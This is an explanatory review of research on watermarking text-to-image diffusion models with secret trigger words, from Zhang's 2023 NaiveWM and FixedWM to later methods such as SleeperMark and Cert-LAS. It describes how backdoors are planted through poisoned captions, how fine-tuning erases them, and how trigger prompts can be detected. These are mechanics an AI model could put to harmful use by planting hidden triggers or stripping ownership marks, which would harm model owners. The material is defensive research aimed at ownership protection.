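# Yang Zhang's work on watermarking text-to-image diffusion models for ownership and attribution

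## Diffusion models and ownership marks up to spring 2023

Yang Zhang is a tenured computer scientist at CISPA, the Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, who works on the privacy, safety and security of machine learning. In May 2023 his group proposed a watermark for text-to-image diffusion models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The watermark is a secret word that, when included in a prompt, makes the marked model generate a picture its owner chose in advance. An owner who suspects that a rival service runs on a copied model can enter the word and check whether that picture appears. *Watermarking Diffusion Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), with Zhang as last author, describes two versions, NaiveWM and FixedWM. Most of the method's components already existed by that spring.

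Model owners want ownership marks mostly because a model is expensive to train, while copying its weights, the numbers learned in training, costs almost nothing. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors to train, according to the model card on Replicate's *Stable Diffusion* page. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) cites a cloud computing bill of about $600,000.

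An owner can also object to how a model is used even when nobody has stolen it. The developers of Stable Diffusion gave the weights away under a licence. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, anybody may redistribute them or sell a service built on them, provided they pass the same use restrictions on to their users. Liu and colleagues mention owners who release a model for non-commercial use only and want to enforce that restriction.

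It is hard to prove that a model has been copied. A company that runs a copy will often expose only a website or a programming interface, so the owner can send prompts and receive pictures but cannot inspect the weights. Even when the weights are available, a simple comparison can fail because, as Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) point out in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, a little further training changes the weights but leaves the model's abilities intact.

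### How a latent diffusion model works

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise step by step, starting from pure noise. To learn this it needs noisy pictures, which are easy to make. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed random noise into each training picture over 1,000 steps. Nobody has to run those steps one at a time, because a formula jumps straight to step $t$:

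$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. On the schedule Ho and colleagues used, the original picture's weight in the mixture ends below one per cent.

The network then receives the noisy picture and the step number, and has to predict the noise. Whoever trains it added that noise and so already has the right answer. To draw something new, the finished model starts from pure noise, subtracts a portion of the noise it predicts, adds back a little fresh randomness, and repeats until it reaches the first step. (Ho and colleagues also tried having the network predict the clean picture directly, and got worse samples early on.)

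Doing all this on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single processor. Their latent diffusion model instead works on a compressed representation of the image. An encoder shrinks the image, so at a factor of 8 per side, 512 by 512 pixels become a 64 by 64 grid. The model adds and removes noise on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels in one pass. Training is very slow at a factor of 1 or 2, and at 32 the compression loses too much information.

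That leaves the prompt. A text encoder turns it into the numbers that steer image generation, and these enter the denoising network, a design known as a U-Net, through cross-attention layers, which weigh the words differently for different parts of the picture. Rombach and colleagues trained a text-to-image model of this kind with 1.45 billion parameters. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

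$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training takes a picture and its caption $y$, compresses the picture to $z_0$, and adds the amount of noise set by a random step $t$ to get $z_t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise from $z_t$, $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau_\theta(y)$. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise, averaged over many pictures, captions, steps and draws of noise. It doesn't depend on whether a caption is a sensible description, so if the training pairs match a nonsense word with a particular picture, the model will learn to draw that picture for that word.

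Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, exploits this. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) took three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, captioned them all "a [V] dog", and continued training every layer of the model. The "[V]" stands for a rare token, and tokens are the fragments into which the model splits text. After about 1,000 training steps, or five minutes on one A100, the model could draw that dog at the Acropolis or getting a haircut.

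Ruiz and colleagues chose the word by searching the vocabulary for rare tokens. Ordinary words like "unique" have a meaning that the model must first unlearn. Random strings such as "xxy5syt00" are hardly better, since the model may split them into single letters, each with strong associations of its own. They also found that a model trained on one dog gradually loses the ability to generate other dogs, a side effect called language drift. To counter this, they mixed in pictures of ordinary dogs that the model had generated before fine-tuning.

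Personalisation has since moved towards methods that leave the model unchanged, such as PhotoMaker and InstantID, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). A trigger watermark has to change the model, because it must be in the weights to be copied with them. It therefore has the side effects of fine-tuning as well as the convenience.

### Marking the model and marking the picture

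A model watermark is a mark inside a model that lets its owner show that a suspect model is a copy. To check for the mark, the owner must be able to query the suspect model. A content watermark is a mark inside each generated image that shows where the image came from. Fernandez and colleagues phrase the two questions it is used to answer as "Is it generated by my model?" and "Who generated this image?", and answering them requires only the image and a detector.

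In their survey *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models*, Duan, Guan and colleagues (2025) separate watermarks on images from watermarks on models, and place NaiveWM and FixedWM in the second group. The groups overlap somewhat, because finding the owner's signature in every picture from a suspect service is also decent evidence about the model behind it. But a model that reacts only to a secret word leaves no mark in its ordinary pictures, so the owner learns nothing from an image found on the internet.

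### Backdoors put to honest use

The trigger watermark developed from the backdoor attack in machine-learning security. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives a preset wrong answer when the input carries a trigger. Adi and colleagues saw that owners could plant backdoors in their own models and later use them as proof of ownership.

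They worked with classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label (one was labeled "automobile"), and trained the classifier on these together with its normal data. An unrelated model would be unlikely to give the same labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, an unmarked model gave the chosen label for 7% of the abstract images, while the marked models gave it for all of them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. It was 93.42% without the mark, 93.65% when the mark was added after training, and 93.81% when it was included from the start.

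Adi and colleagues also set out requirements for an ownership mark that are still useful for judging later schemes. The marked model must work as well as before. A thief who knows the method must be unable to remove the mark without ruining the model or using nearly as much computation as training a new one. And nobody should be able to claim a model with a key they made up after seeing it. To prevent such false claims, they put the trigger images and labels in a cryptographic commitment, which fixes them without revealing them, and suggest publishing it with a time stamp before any dispute. In the basic version, opening the commitment reveals the triggers, and an adversary can then retrain the model on them, so the owner needs a trustworthy judge.

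In their removal tests, marks embedded from the start of training survived four kinds of fine-tuning roughly intact, but marks added to a finished model did worse. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred categories, resetting the last layer and retraining the whole model sharply reduced the added marks' trigger accuracy. This matters for text-to-image models because nobody wants to pay to train one twice, so the practical option is to add the mark afterwards, even though it is easier to remove.

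Zhang's group worked on ownership marks for image encoders before it worked on diffusion models. *SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) presented the first watermark for pre-trained encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs can build on. An encoder doesn't output labels, so its owner can't mark it with a backdoor that triggers a wrong label. Instead, the owner fine-tunes the encoder to produce special outputs for a set of verification images, and keeps a small decoder network that converts those outputs into a secret vector. The decoder produces a random vector when given outputs from anyone else's encoder.

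The thief in that work can copy an encoder without access to its weights, by sending it many pictures and training a new encoder to imitate its outputs. Cong and colleagues put the cost of this at $72.49 for an encoder that had cost $5,713.92 to train, and in one test the imitation scored 94.4% on a downstream task, against 94.8% for the original. Watermarks usually don't survive this kind of theft, so in SSLGuard the owner also trains an imitation while embedding the mark, and adjusts the trigger until both encoders respond to it.

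### The state of play in March 2023

Two months before the CISPA paper, *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) combined a DreamBooth-style rare token with an Adi-style backdoor. Liu and colleagues nonetheless call themselves the first to protect the intellectual property of diffusion models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw a preset watermark image when given the prompt "[V]". They tried four watermark images, including a photograph of a puppet and a QR code. The fine-tuning updated the whole U-Net and the text encoder, took 15 minutes on four GPUs and needed none of the original training data. They note that, with so little time and data required, an owner could give every version or customer a different pair of prompt and image, like a serial number.

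Training on a single pair has an obvious problem. The loss rewards drawing the watermark image and nothing else, and the model soon answered ordinary prompts with crude pictures that only roughly fitted the text. Adi and colleagues had kept normal data in every batch. Zhao and colleagues did without it, so they added a penalty on change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\eta_t\left\lVert x_\theta^t(\alpha_t\tilde{x}+\sigma_t\epsilon,\,\tilde{c})-\tilde{x}\right\rVert_2^2\right]+\lambda\left\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\right\rVert_1$$

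The first term is the usual denoising loss for the watermark image $\tilde{x}$ and the trigger prompt $\tilde{c}$, written for a network that predicts the clean image instead of the noise. The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix of image and noise, and $\eta_t$ sets how much each step counts. The second term adds up how far each weight in $\theta$ has moved from its value $\hat\theta$ in the original model, a form of penalty that tends to leave most weights unchanged.

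The result depends on $\lambda$, which controls how closely the model stays to the original. When $\lambda$ is zero, the trigger works but ordinary pictures get much worse. When it is too large, the model draws something that looks like a QR code but does not scan. At $10^{-3}$, the code scanned and other prompts still gave good pictures. A QR code suits this test because a phone either reads it or doesn't. The evidence that the other pictures stayed good is weaker, since it is mostly samples for the reader to look at, and Zhao and colleagues concede that a more faithful watermark image still reduces quality somewhat.

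They also tested a trigger containing common words. With "A photo of [V]" instead of the bare token "[V]", the model produced the watermark image just as reliably, but the image also leaked into ordinary prompts containing "a photo of", because fine-tuning ties the image to the whole phrase, including its common words. Such leaks spoil customers' pictures and reveal the secret watermark. With the bare token as the trigger, there was no such leak, and even a normal sentence containing "[V]" produced a normal picture. They therefore strongly recommend using a rare identifier.

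The recipe does not cover one item on Adi and colleagues' list. A thief who holds the weights could implant a different word and picture in the same 15 minutes, and a judge would then face two people with working triggers. Without something like the time-stamped envelope, the demonstration does not show whose trigger came first.

Stable Signature, also from March 2023, instead marks every output. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tune only the decoder, which takes about a minute on one GPU, so that each image contains a hidden 48-bit signature that a separate network can read. They detected 99% of unaltered marked images, and 84% after cropping to a tenth of the original, using a threshold that they calculated would flag one unmarked image in a billion.

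## May 2023: NaiveWM and FixedWM

Liu and colleagues design their watermark for a dispute between a model's owner and a thief who either copies the weights or trains an imitation of the owner's service. They assume that the thief understands latent diffusion models and may have full access to the stolen one, which is realistic when the owner has released the weights. The thief does not need the training data.

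The owner wants to be able to prove ownership at any time without reducing the quality of the model's images. Liu and colleagues reject content watermarks for this purpose as fragile, because scaling or flipping an image can destroy them. That was a little harsh by May 2023, since Stable Signature's hidden code usually survived heavy cropping. A trigger still avoids the problem, because the owner requests the test image directly from the suspect model, so edits to its other images don't matter.

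### One caption, two methods

NaiveWM starts from a collection of captioned photographs for fine-tuning. In some examples, the owner inserts the trigger after a randomly chosen word of the caption and replaces the photograph with the watermark image. The share of examples altered this way, called the poisoning ratio, is one in ten by default.

Liu and colleagues used the trigger "ikun" in their main experiments. With this trigger, NaiveWM might change the made-up caption "a brown dog runs across the grass" to "a brown dog runs ikun across the grass" and pair it with the watermark image. It puts the trigger in a different place in the next altered caption, so the model learns to react to it anywhere in a caption.

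The owner then fine-tunes the entire model on the mixture with the usual denoising loss. If $p$ is the poisoning ratio, the average loss is

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}} + p\,L_{\text{wm}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the normal pairs and $L_{\text{wm}}$ the loss on the pairs with the trigger. The clean pairs keep the model drawing ordinary pictures. In Zhao and colleagues' recipe, which had no clean pairs, a penalty on changes to the weights did that job.

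FixedWM responds only when the trigger follows the second word, as in "a brown ikun dog runs across the grass". Liu and colleagues first tried to teach this with only clean pairs and correctly placed triggers, but this failed. They write only that the method had no effect on the model, apparently meaning that the model didn't learn the position. That would make sense, because "ikun" always comes with the watermark image in such a dataset, so the model can get a low loss by responding to the word regardless of its position.

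They solved this by adding prompts with the trigger in other positions, paired with normal photographs. The word alone then no longer predicts the picture, so the model has to learn where it stands. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these counterexamples they used. For the made-up caption, the training pairs look like this:

| Prompt | Picture in NaiveWM training | Picture in FixedWM training |
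|---|---|---|
| a brown dog runs across the grass | photograph of the dog | photograph of the dog |
| a brown ikun dog runs across the grass | watermark image | watermark image |
| a brown dog runs ikun across the grass | watermark image | photograph of the dog |

The position rule is harder to learn than it looks because Liu and colleagues count the trigger's position in words, but the model receives tokens. If the second word is rare and splits into three tokens, the trigger moves two tokens to the right.

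The rule is meant to make the trigger harder to detect. Someone who has heard about "ikun" and tries it at the end of a prompt gets an ordinary picture. The extra protection is modest because a seven-word caption has only seven places to try. The rule also doesn't make the prompt look any less odd. Liu and colleagues want a prompt with the trigger to keep its meaning and read as fluently as a natural sentence, but "a brown ikun dog" hardly reads that way.

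### Why a nonsense word

The model in these experiments uses BERT, a language model from Google, as its text encoder. BERT's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. It turns "chicken" into a single token because that word is in the vocabulary, but it has to build "ikun", which isn't, from two fragments. Combining fragments lets the tokenizer represent words it has never seen.

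Liu and colleagues see the splitting as an advantage. They argue that a meaningless word lies far from the other words of the prompt in the text encoder's numerical representation, so the original model ignores it. The owner can then attach a picture to the word without overwriting an existing meaning. The DreamBooth researchers had considered such splitting a drawback.

### Picture quality

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained latent diffusion model but did not say which one. Their description fits CompVis' *ldm-text2im-large-256*, a public model on Hugging Face that uses BERT as its text encoder. They took the captions and photographs from MS COCO 2017, a dataset of everyday scenes with 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images.

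To measure quality, they generated 5,000 pictures from validation captions and compared them with the real photographs. Their main measure was the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those lists for the real pictures ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

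A lower FID score means the two groups are more alike. Because FID compares groups, a watermark that leaked into one ordinary picture in a thousand would barely change the score.

The original model scored 28.265 and NaiveWM 29.456, an increase of 4.2%. Liu and colleagues describe this in their text as a reduction of 6.796%, which doesn't match the size or direction of the change in their table. FixedWM scored 31.690 on prompts without the trigger, 12.1% above the original. That increase is nearly three times NaiveWM's, though they describe the two results as similar.

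With the trigger in the wrong position, FixedWM had an FID of 32.468. Fine-tuning probably doesn't account for all of the increase, because the table also lists an FID of 29.564 for what appears to be the original model with the trigger, "ikun", in its prompts. Adding the word raised the original model's FID by 1.3 points, slightly more than NaiveWM did.

The comparison also lacks a control model fine-tuned for just as long on clean COCO pairs, which would have isolated the watermark's effect. The baseline is the model as downloaded, while the marked models had further training on COCO pictures. That training should, if anything, make their output look more like COCO, which is what the test measures, so the watermark could harm image quality more than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues also didn't test prompts unlike COCO captions, such as requests for paintings or logos.

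They also report four other measures of image quality, which hardly changed. This is weak evidence that quality held up, because the measures compare each generated picture with the photograph that belongs to its caption, and no text-to-image model will reproduce a particular photograph from a one-line description. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1, the original model scored only 0.114. One of the four, VIFp, was 0.013 both for the original model and for a NaiveWM model that drew the watermark in every picture, so it did not detect even a complete failure.

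### How well the watermark image comes back

The watermark image shows a figure with a centre parting, grey hair, a chicken's face, overalls and a basketball. Liu and colleagues generated 100 pictures with each method, and report that they contain these basic elements. The match is approximate. They measured it by mean squared error, or MSE, the average squared difference between the pixels of two images:

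$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-w_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ and $w_i$ are the pixel values of the generated picture and the watermark image. The average error was 0.118 for NaiveWM and 0.121 for FixedWM, compared with 0.208 and 0.236 for clean models, so the watermark roughly halved the error.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, which Liu and colleagues don't specify, an MSE of 0.118 means a typical error of about a third of the brightness range. Seeing a grey-haired chicken with a basketball would probably convince a person more than that number. MSE compares pixels in the same position, so it can be high even when a figure is recognisable but shifted slightly to the left.

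The reported results are also only averages. An average of 0.118 could come from 100 moderately good copies, or from many excellent ones and a few failures. The difference matters to an owner who can send only a few prompts to a suspect service before being noticed.

### More watermark, worse pictures

A higher poisoning ratio gives the model more practice at drawing the watermark image and less at drawing everything else. Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.05 to 1.0, and FID changed as follows:

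| Poisoning ratio | NaiveWM | FixedWM, no trigger | FixedWM, trigger in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 28.265 | 28.265 | 29.564 |
| 0.05 | 28.922 | 28.699 | 30.014 |
| 0.1 | 29.456 | 31.690 | 32.468 |
| 0.2 | 29.348 | 31.113 | 32.695 |
| 0.5 | 62.348 | 36.603 | 39.729 |
| 1.0 | 262.932 | 232.940 | 351.892 |

At a ratio of 1.0, every picture they inspected contained the watermark, with or without the trigger. This happens because the clean term in the loss formula vanishes when $p$ is 1, so the model can minimise its loss by drawing the same picture for every prompt.

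The damage grows unevenly as the ratio rises. Between 0.1 and 0.2, FID falls slightly for both methods on prompts without the trigger, which suggests that differences of about half a point are noise. The watermark image gets more accurate as the ratio rises, so 0.2 looks like a better choice than the default of 0.1. At 0.5, NaiveWM's FID more than doubles, while FixedWM's rises by about 30%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap, but FixedWM's counterexamples, which pair the trigger with normal photographs, may give the model extra training in distinguishing the two cases.

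Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the trigger from one token to five. Longer triggers made NaiveWM's watermark images more accurate but its ordinary pictures slightly worse, with FID rising from 28.67 at one token to 31.113 at five. FixedWM's error fell and then rose, reaching about 0.200 with a three-token trigger, not far below the 0.236 of a clean model. They examined 100 pictures made with that trigger and found very little of the watermark image in them. They conclude that long, complex triggers are hard to combine with the position rule.

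That may be right, but they used only one trigger for each length, so the choice of word could also explain the result. (They say they use five triggers but list four: "chicken", "ikun", "i-kun" and "[i-kun]".) "Chicken" is a particularly awkward comparison because it has the best FID of NaiveWM's triggers, yet it is the kind of everyday word that Liu and colleagues advise against. A customer who asked for a chicken would presumably get the watermark image, and FID would not reflect this unless many test captions mentioned chickens.

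### Missing tests

To use the watermark as evidence, an owner needs an MSE threshold below which a suspect model counts as a copy. Liu and colleagues don't set one. They also don't report a false positive rate, meaning how often the test would flag a model that isn't a copy. To estimate it, they would need to send the trigger to many unrelated models and count how many score below the threshold. They compare only with clean models and report only the average error for each method. Without a false positive rate, we can only guess that an unrelated model is very unlikely to draw a chicken in overalls by accident.

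Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that they developed a framework for evaluating watermarks under "various types of attacks and distortions", but they report no such experiment. They tested only the model as the owner left it, although their threat model assumes a thief with full access, who has no reason to leave it unchanged. They also did not test whether the trigger survives when a thief trains an imitation, even though Zhang's group had built SSLGuard to withstand that kind of theft.

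Zhang and his coauthors acknowledge that fine-tuning requires powerful hardware and took about eight hours for 60,000 steps, and that the fine-tuning data can introduce biases of its own. Training such a model from scratch takes far longer than eight hours, but Zhao and colleagues needed only 15 minutes.

The other, more serious limitation, which Liu and colleagues concede, is that an adversary who already knows the watermark can easily erase it with existing techniques. An owner who reveals the trigger in one dispute may therefore be unable to use it in the next. Like Zhao and colleagues, they propose no time-stamped commitment to settle rival claims.

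### The claim to be first

Liu and colleagues call their work the "first-ever method of injecting watermarks into LDMs", or latent diffusion models. That is wrong, because Zhao and colleagues had already watermarked Stable Diffusion, which is a latent diffusion model. Liu and colleagues don't cite this earlier recipe, and the two groups may well have worked in parallel. FixedWM's position rule and the measurements of how the poisoning ratio affects quality are still new compared with the earlier work.

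The paper does not seem to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. CISPA's *Yugeng Liu* page does not list it, though it does list *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, which the same five people published at a leading security conference in 2023. Zhang (2026), in *CV*, lists 128 conference and journal papers up to January 2026, but not this one. The paper reads like an early draft. Its abstract introduces diffusion models as a tool for predicting how information spreads through a population, which is a different field that uses the same name. Researchers still cite the paper, including Duan and colleagues in their survey.

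## Later tests of trigger watermarks, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 paper left open whether its watermark survives further training. Haozhe Liu, Wentian Zhang and colleagues, who had no part in that paper, tested this in *"Lazy" Layers to Make Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models More Traceable* (2024). They rebuilt FixedWM on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the marked model on ordinary captioned photographs. They did the same with Stable Signature and with Zhao and colleagues' recipe, which later papers call WatermarkDM.

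### What ordinary fine-tuning did to FixedWM

Haozhe Liu and colleagues embedded the watermark using half of the MS COCO training set, then fine-tuned the model on the other half for up to 6,000 steps of 128 images each. The second half contained no triggers, so someone who only wanted to adapt the model could damage the watermark in the same way without knowing it was there.

They report a response rate, which measures how accurately the marked model responds to its trigger, and a verification rate, which measures how often the test distinguishes the marked model from an independent one. The independent model here is Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a watermark. FixedWM's response rate was 87.51% before fine-tuning. In the table, AIAO is the group's own method.

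| Watermark | Response, 1,000 steps | Response, 6,000 steps | Verification, 1,000 steps | Verification, 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixedWM | 58.21% | 49.80% | 60.24% | 58.72% |
| Stable Signature | 65.02% | 59.72% | 53.94% | 51.29% |
| WatermarkDM | 67.52% | 57.00% | 73.19% | 71.81% |
| AIAO | 99.87% | 99.68% | 95.71% | 91.08% |

Haozhe Liu and colleagues don't state a chance level for either rate. Guessing which of two models carries a mark would be right half the time, and several detectors that failed in another of their experiments scored about 50%. FixedWM's 58.72% is therefore only about nine points above chance.

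The response rate of 49.80% is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define a correct response for FixedWM, but it is probably close to guessing too. If half the pictures still showed the watermark image, the owner would have good evidence, and the verification rate should be well above 59%.

They also don't report whether each FixedWM verdict rests on one picture or many. This matters because an owner can repeat the query. Suppose each verdict used one picture and was right 58.72% of the time, independently of the others and equally often for marked and unmarked models. With about 330 pictures, an owner could then detect 95% of copies while wrongly accusing one unrelated model in a million. However, the owner would have to send many unusual prompts to a suspect service, and the errors may not be independent, since the same trigger produces every picture.

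More queries can amplify a weak watermark signal, but they don't help if the signal is gone. In another of their experiments, a model that generated churches was then trained to generate bedrooms. AIAO's verification rate afterwards was 82.94% with one sample and 96.63% with a hundred. Two methods that compare images stayed at about 50% even with a hundred samples.

Picture quality barely declined. FixedWM had an FID of 14.90, slightly better than the original model's 15.63, which fits the suspicion that training on COCO makes a model look better when the test also uses COCO. The group also tested a control missing from the 2023 paper, an unmarked model with similar further training, which scored between 15.20 and 15.75. The 12% rise in FID reported in 2023 therefore doesn't seem to be an unavoidable effect of the position rule.

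Haozhe Liu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, so they had little reason to make them perform well. In their appendix, they describe the rebuilt FixedWM only as using a caption with a special word. For Stable Signature, they used the official release, which is based on Stable Diffusion 2.1, so that comparison is less direct. Still, FixedWM also did badly when they fine-tuned on bird photographs, with a response rate of 54.23% after only 500 steps.

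### Busy and lazy layers

To find out why fine-tuning erases triggers, the group trained Stable Diffusion on dog photographs captioned "A cat" and measured how much each layer's weights changed. The weights changed a lot in a few layers, which the group calls busy, and hardly at all in most layers, which it calls lazy.

They then fine-tuned a model that drew cats to draw dogs instead, and copied only the 50 busiest layers, about 23% of the total, back into the original cat model. This improved its FID on dogs by about 70%, while copying the other 170 layers instead changed it little. Most of the busiest layers were cross-attention layers, which carry the prompt, including any trigger word, into the picture.

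AIAO, short for arbitrary-in–arbitrary-out, reduces the mark's dependence on busy layers. During training, the owner picks two layers at random. At the earlier one, the owner forces the signs of 5% of the values to follow a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, and trains the model to produce another secret pattern at the later one. The owner keeps choosing new pairs, so the mark doesn't depend on any single route. If $C_b$ busy layers lie evenly among $L$ layers, the expected number between layers $i$ and $j$ is

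$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid i,j]=C_b\,\frac{j-i}{L}$$

A path that starts at a random point in the network has, on average, half the network ahead of it. If it ends at a random later point, it covers half of that distance on average. The average path therefore crosses a quarter of the busy layers, whereas a watermark that runs from prompt to image crosses all of them.

A second part of the training penalizes the model for producing the secret pattern without the trigger. With neither part, the response rate fell from 100% to 20.42% after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. The rate was 72.36% with random layers alone, 84.91% with the penalty alone, and 99.90% with both. The penalty mattered at least as much as the random layers, so the busy-layer account is plausible but can't be the whole explanation.

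AIAO's main drawback is that the verifier must read and alter values inside the suspect model. Haozhe Liu and colleagues reply that a court could order this access. But an owner who can only send prompts to a website, the situation FixedWM was meant for, still has no evidence to take to court. The group also adapted the idea to query-only checks and tested it on a different trigger watermark, where it raised the success rate only from 67.93% to 76.59%.

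### SleeperMark separates the trigger from the prompt's meaning

SleeperMark, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, needs only the suspect model's pictures to detect its watermark. In the *SleeperMark* paper, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning destroys older watermarks because they depend on what prompts mean to the model, and fine-tuning changes those meanings. WatermarkDM, for example, trains the model to associate one particular prompt with one particular picture.

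Their trigger is a rare string of characters that the owner puts in front of any normal prompt. The model draws what the prompt describes, but hides a 48-bit message in the picture. Wang and colleagues first train an encoder that turns the message into a faint pattern $\delta$ in the compressed image, and a decoder that reads it back. They then fine-tune part of the U-Net with this loss:

$$\begin{aligned}L=\mathbb{E}\big[&\eta\,w_1(t)\lVert\hat z_\theta(y^*)-(\hat z_{\text{orig}}(y^*)+\delta)\rVert^2\\&+w_2(t)\lVert\hat z_\theta(y^*)-\hat z_{\text{orig}}(y^*)\rVert^2+\lVert\hat z_\theta(y)-\hat z_{\text{orig}}(y)\rVert^2\big]\end{aligned}$$

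Here $y$ is a normal prompt and $y^*$ is the same prompt with the trigger. At noise step $t$, $\hat z_\theta$ is the marked model's estimate of the finished image and $\hat z_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's. The first term adds the hidden pattern when the trigger is present, and $\eta$ sets its strength. The other two terms keep the marked model close to the original. The weight $w_1$ is large when little noise remains, and $w_2$ is large when a lot remains, so the pattern enters late in generation. Because the same pattern must appear for thousands of different prompts, the model learns to associate it with the trigger and not with any subject.

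Wang and colleagues count how many triggered pictures pass a threshold that at most one unmarked picture in a million would pass. The threshold is at least 41 matching bits out of 48, assuming that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture are like coin tosses. This gives an owner the false positive rate that the 2023 paper lacked, although the rate depends on that assumption.

They tested DreamBooth, LoRA and ControlNet, three common kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small add-on matrices, and they used it to teach the model the style of the Naruto comics. ControlNet teaches the model to follow an outline.

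| Fine-tuning | WatermarkDM pictures detected | SleeperMark pictures detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| LoRA at its largest size, 2,000 steps | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | 21.0% | 93.4% |
| ControlNet, 20,000 steps | 0.0% | 95.5% |

WatermarkDM looks much worse here than in Haozhe Liu and colleagues' test, but the two results are compatible, because a signal that distinguishes two models 72% of the time can easily fail a one-in-a-million threshold on every picture. Wang and colleagues cite FixedWM but did not test it.

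SleeperMark also affects normal pictures less than WatermarkDM does, with an FID of 16.72 against 19.07, compared with 16.24 for the original model. Its mark fades faster under DreamBooth, which updates all the weights, and it adds the same pattern to every triggered picture, which somebody might detect. A judge also can't see the mark, so the owner has to explain a decoder and a statistical test, while FixedWM's picture of a chicken with a basketball needs no explanation.

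### Trigger words look odd

FixedWM, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark all use a strange piece of text as the trigger, and the suspect service sees it before its model does. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how strange. Two of them had also worked on SleeperMark. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score each prompt $p$:

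$$S_{\text{in}}(p)=\sigma\left(\max_i \frac{m_i(p)}{q_i(p)}\right)$$

$m_i$ measures how surprising word $i$ is given the words before it, and $q_i$ measures how surprising it is without them. The function $\sigma$ maps the largest ratio to a score below 1. WatermarkDM's prompts scored 96.42% and SleeperMark's 95.81%.

These figures are suspicion scores, not shares of prompts caught, and their scale isn't entirely clear. Surprise can't be negative, so the formula as printed never gives less than 50%, yet Qi and colleagues report 12.5% for the plain prompts of their own method. They also don't say how many innocent prompts a filter would flag. A commercial service would want to know this before blocking prompts, because innocent prompts can also contain odd names and typing errors.

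A second score compares how much pictures from one prompt differ from each other with and without the trigger. WatermarkDM scored 93.30% because its trigger keeps producing the same picture. SleeperMark, whose triggered pictures are as varied as ordinary ones, scored 2.45%.

Qi and colleagues did not evaluate FixedWM, but there is little reason to expect it to do better than WatermarkDM. To run the test, the owner has to send the service a nonsense word, and the position rule doesn't make that word less odd. The pictures would probably reveal the test too, since FixedWM also produces one preset image.

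### A mark without a trigger

Cert-LAS needs no trigger. The owner prompts the suspect model with "a photo of a cat" and runs the resulting images through a private classifier, which is itself a diffusion model. The classifier adds noise to each image and checks whether "cat" or "dog" better helps it predict that noise. During training, the owner adjusts the marked model so that its cats still look like cats to people but the private classifier slightly favours "dog", with a target of 55% to 45%.

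The classifier gave the chosen answer for 12.5% of pictures from an unmarked reference model. The reported gap between that model and the marked one implies a rate of 100% for the marked model. Qi and colleagues also tested eleven unmarked suspect models, including nine fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. The highest rate among these was 31.2%, below the 42.6% needed to claim ownership.

"Certified" refers to a mathematical guarantee. The verifier adds random noise to the suspect model's weights, generates pictures, and repeats this many times. If a thief has changed the weights only a little compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the stolen model resemble noisy copies of the original, and the test result can't change much. Suppose a share $p$ of the original's noisy copies reach a given score. After a change $\delta$ to the weights, the share is still at least

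$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert_\sigma\right),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\sigma=\sqrt{\sum_l\frac{\lVert\delta^l\rVert_2^2}{\sigma_l^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\delta^l$ the change in layer $l$, and $\sigma_l$ the noise level there. Layers that move more during fine-tuning get more noise, which makes a change to them count for less. At the default noise level, the guarantee holds up to a distance of 1.48. A share of 99% could then fall to 80%, but no further.

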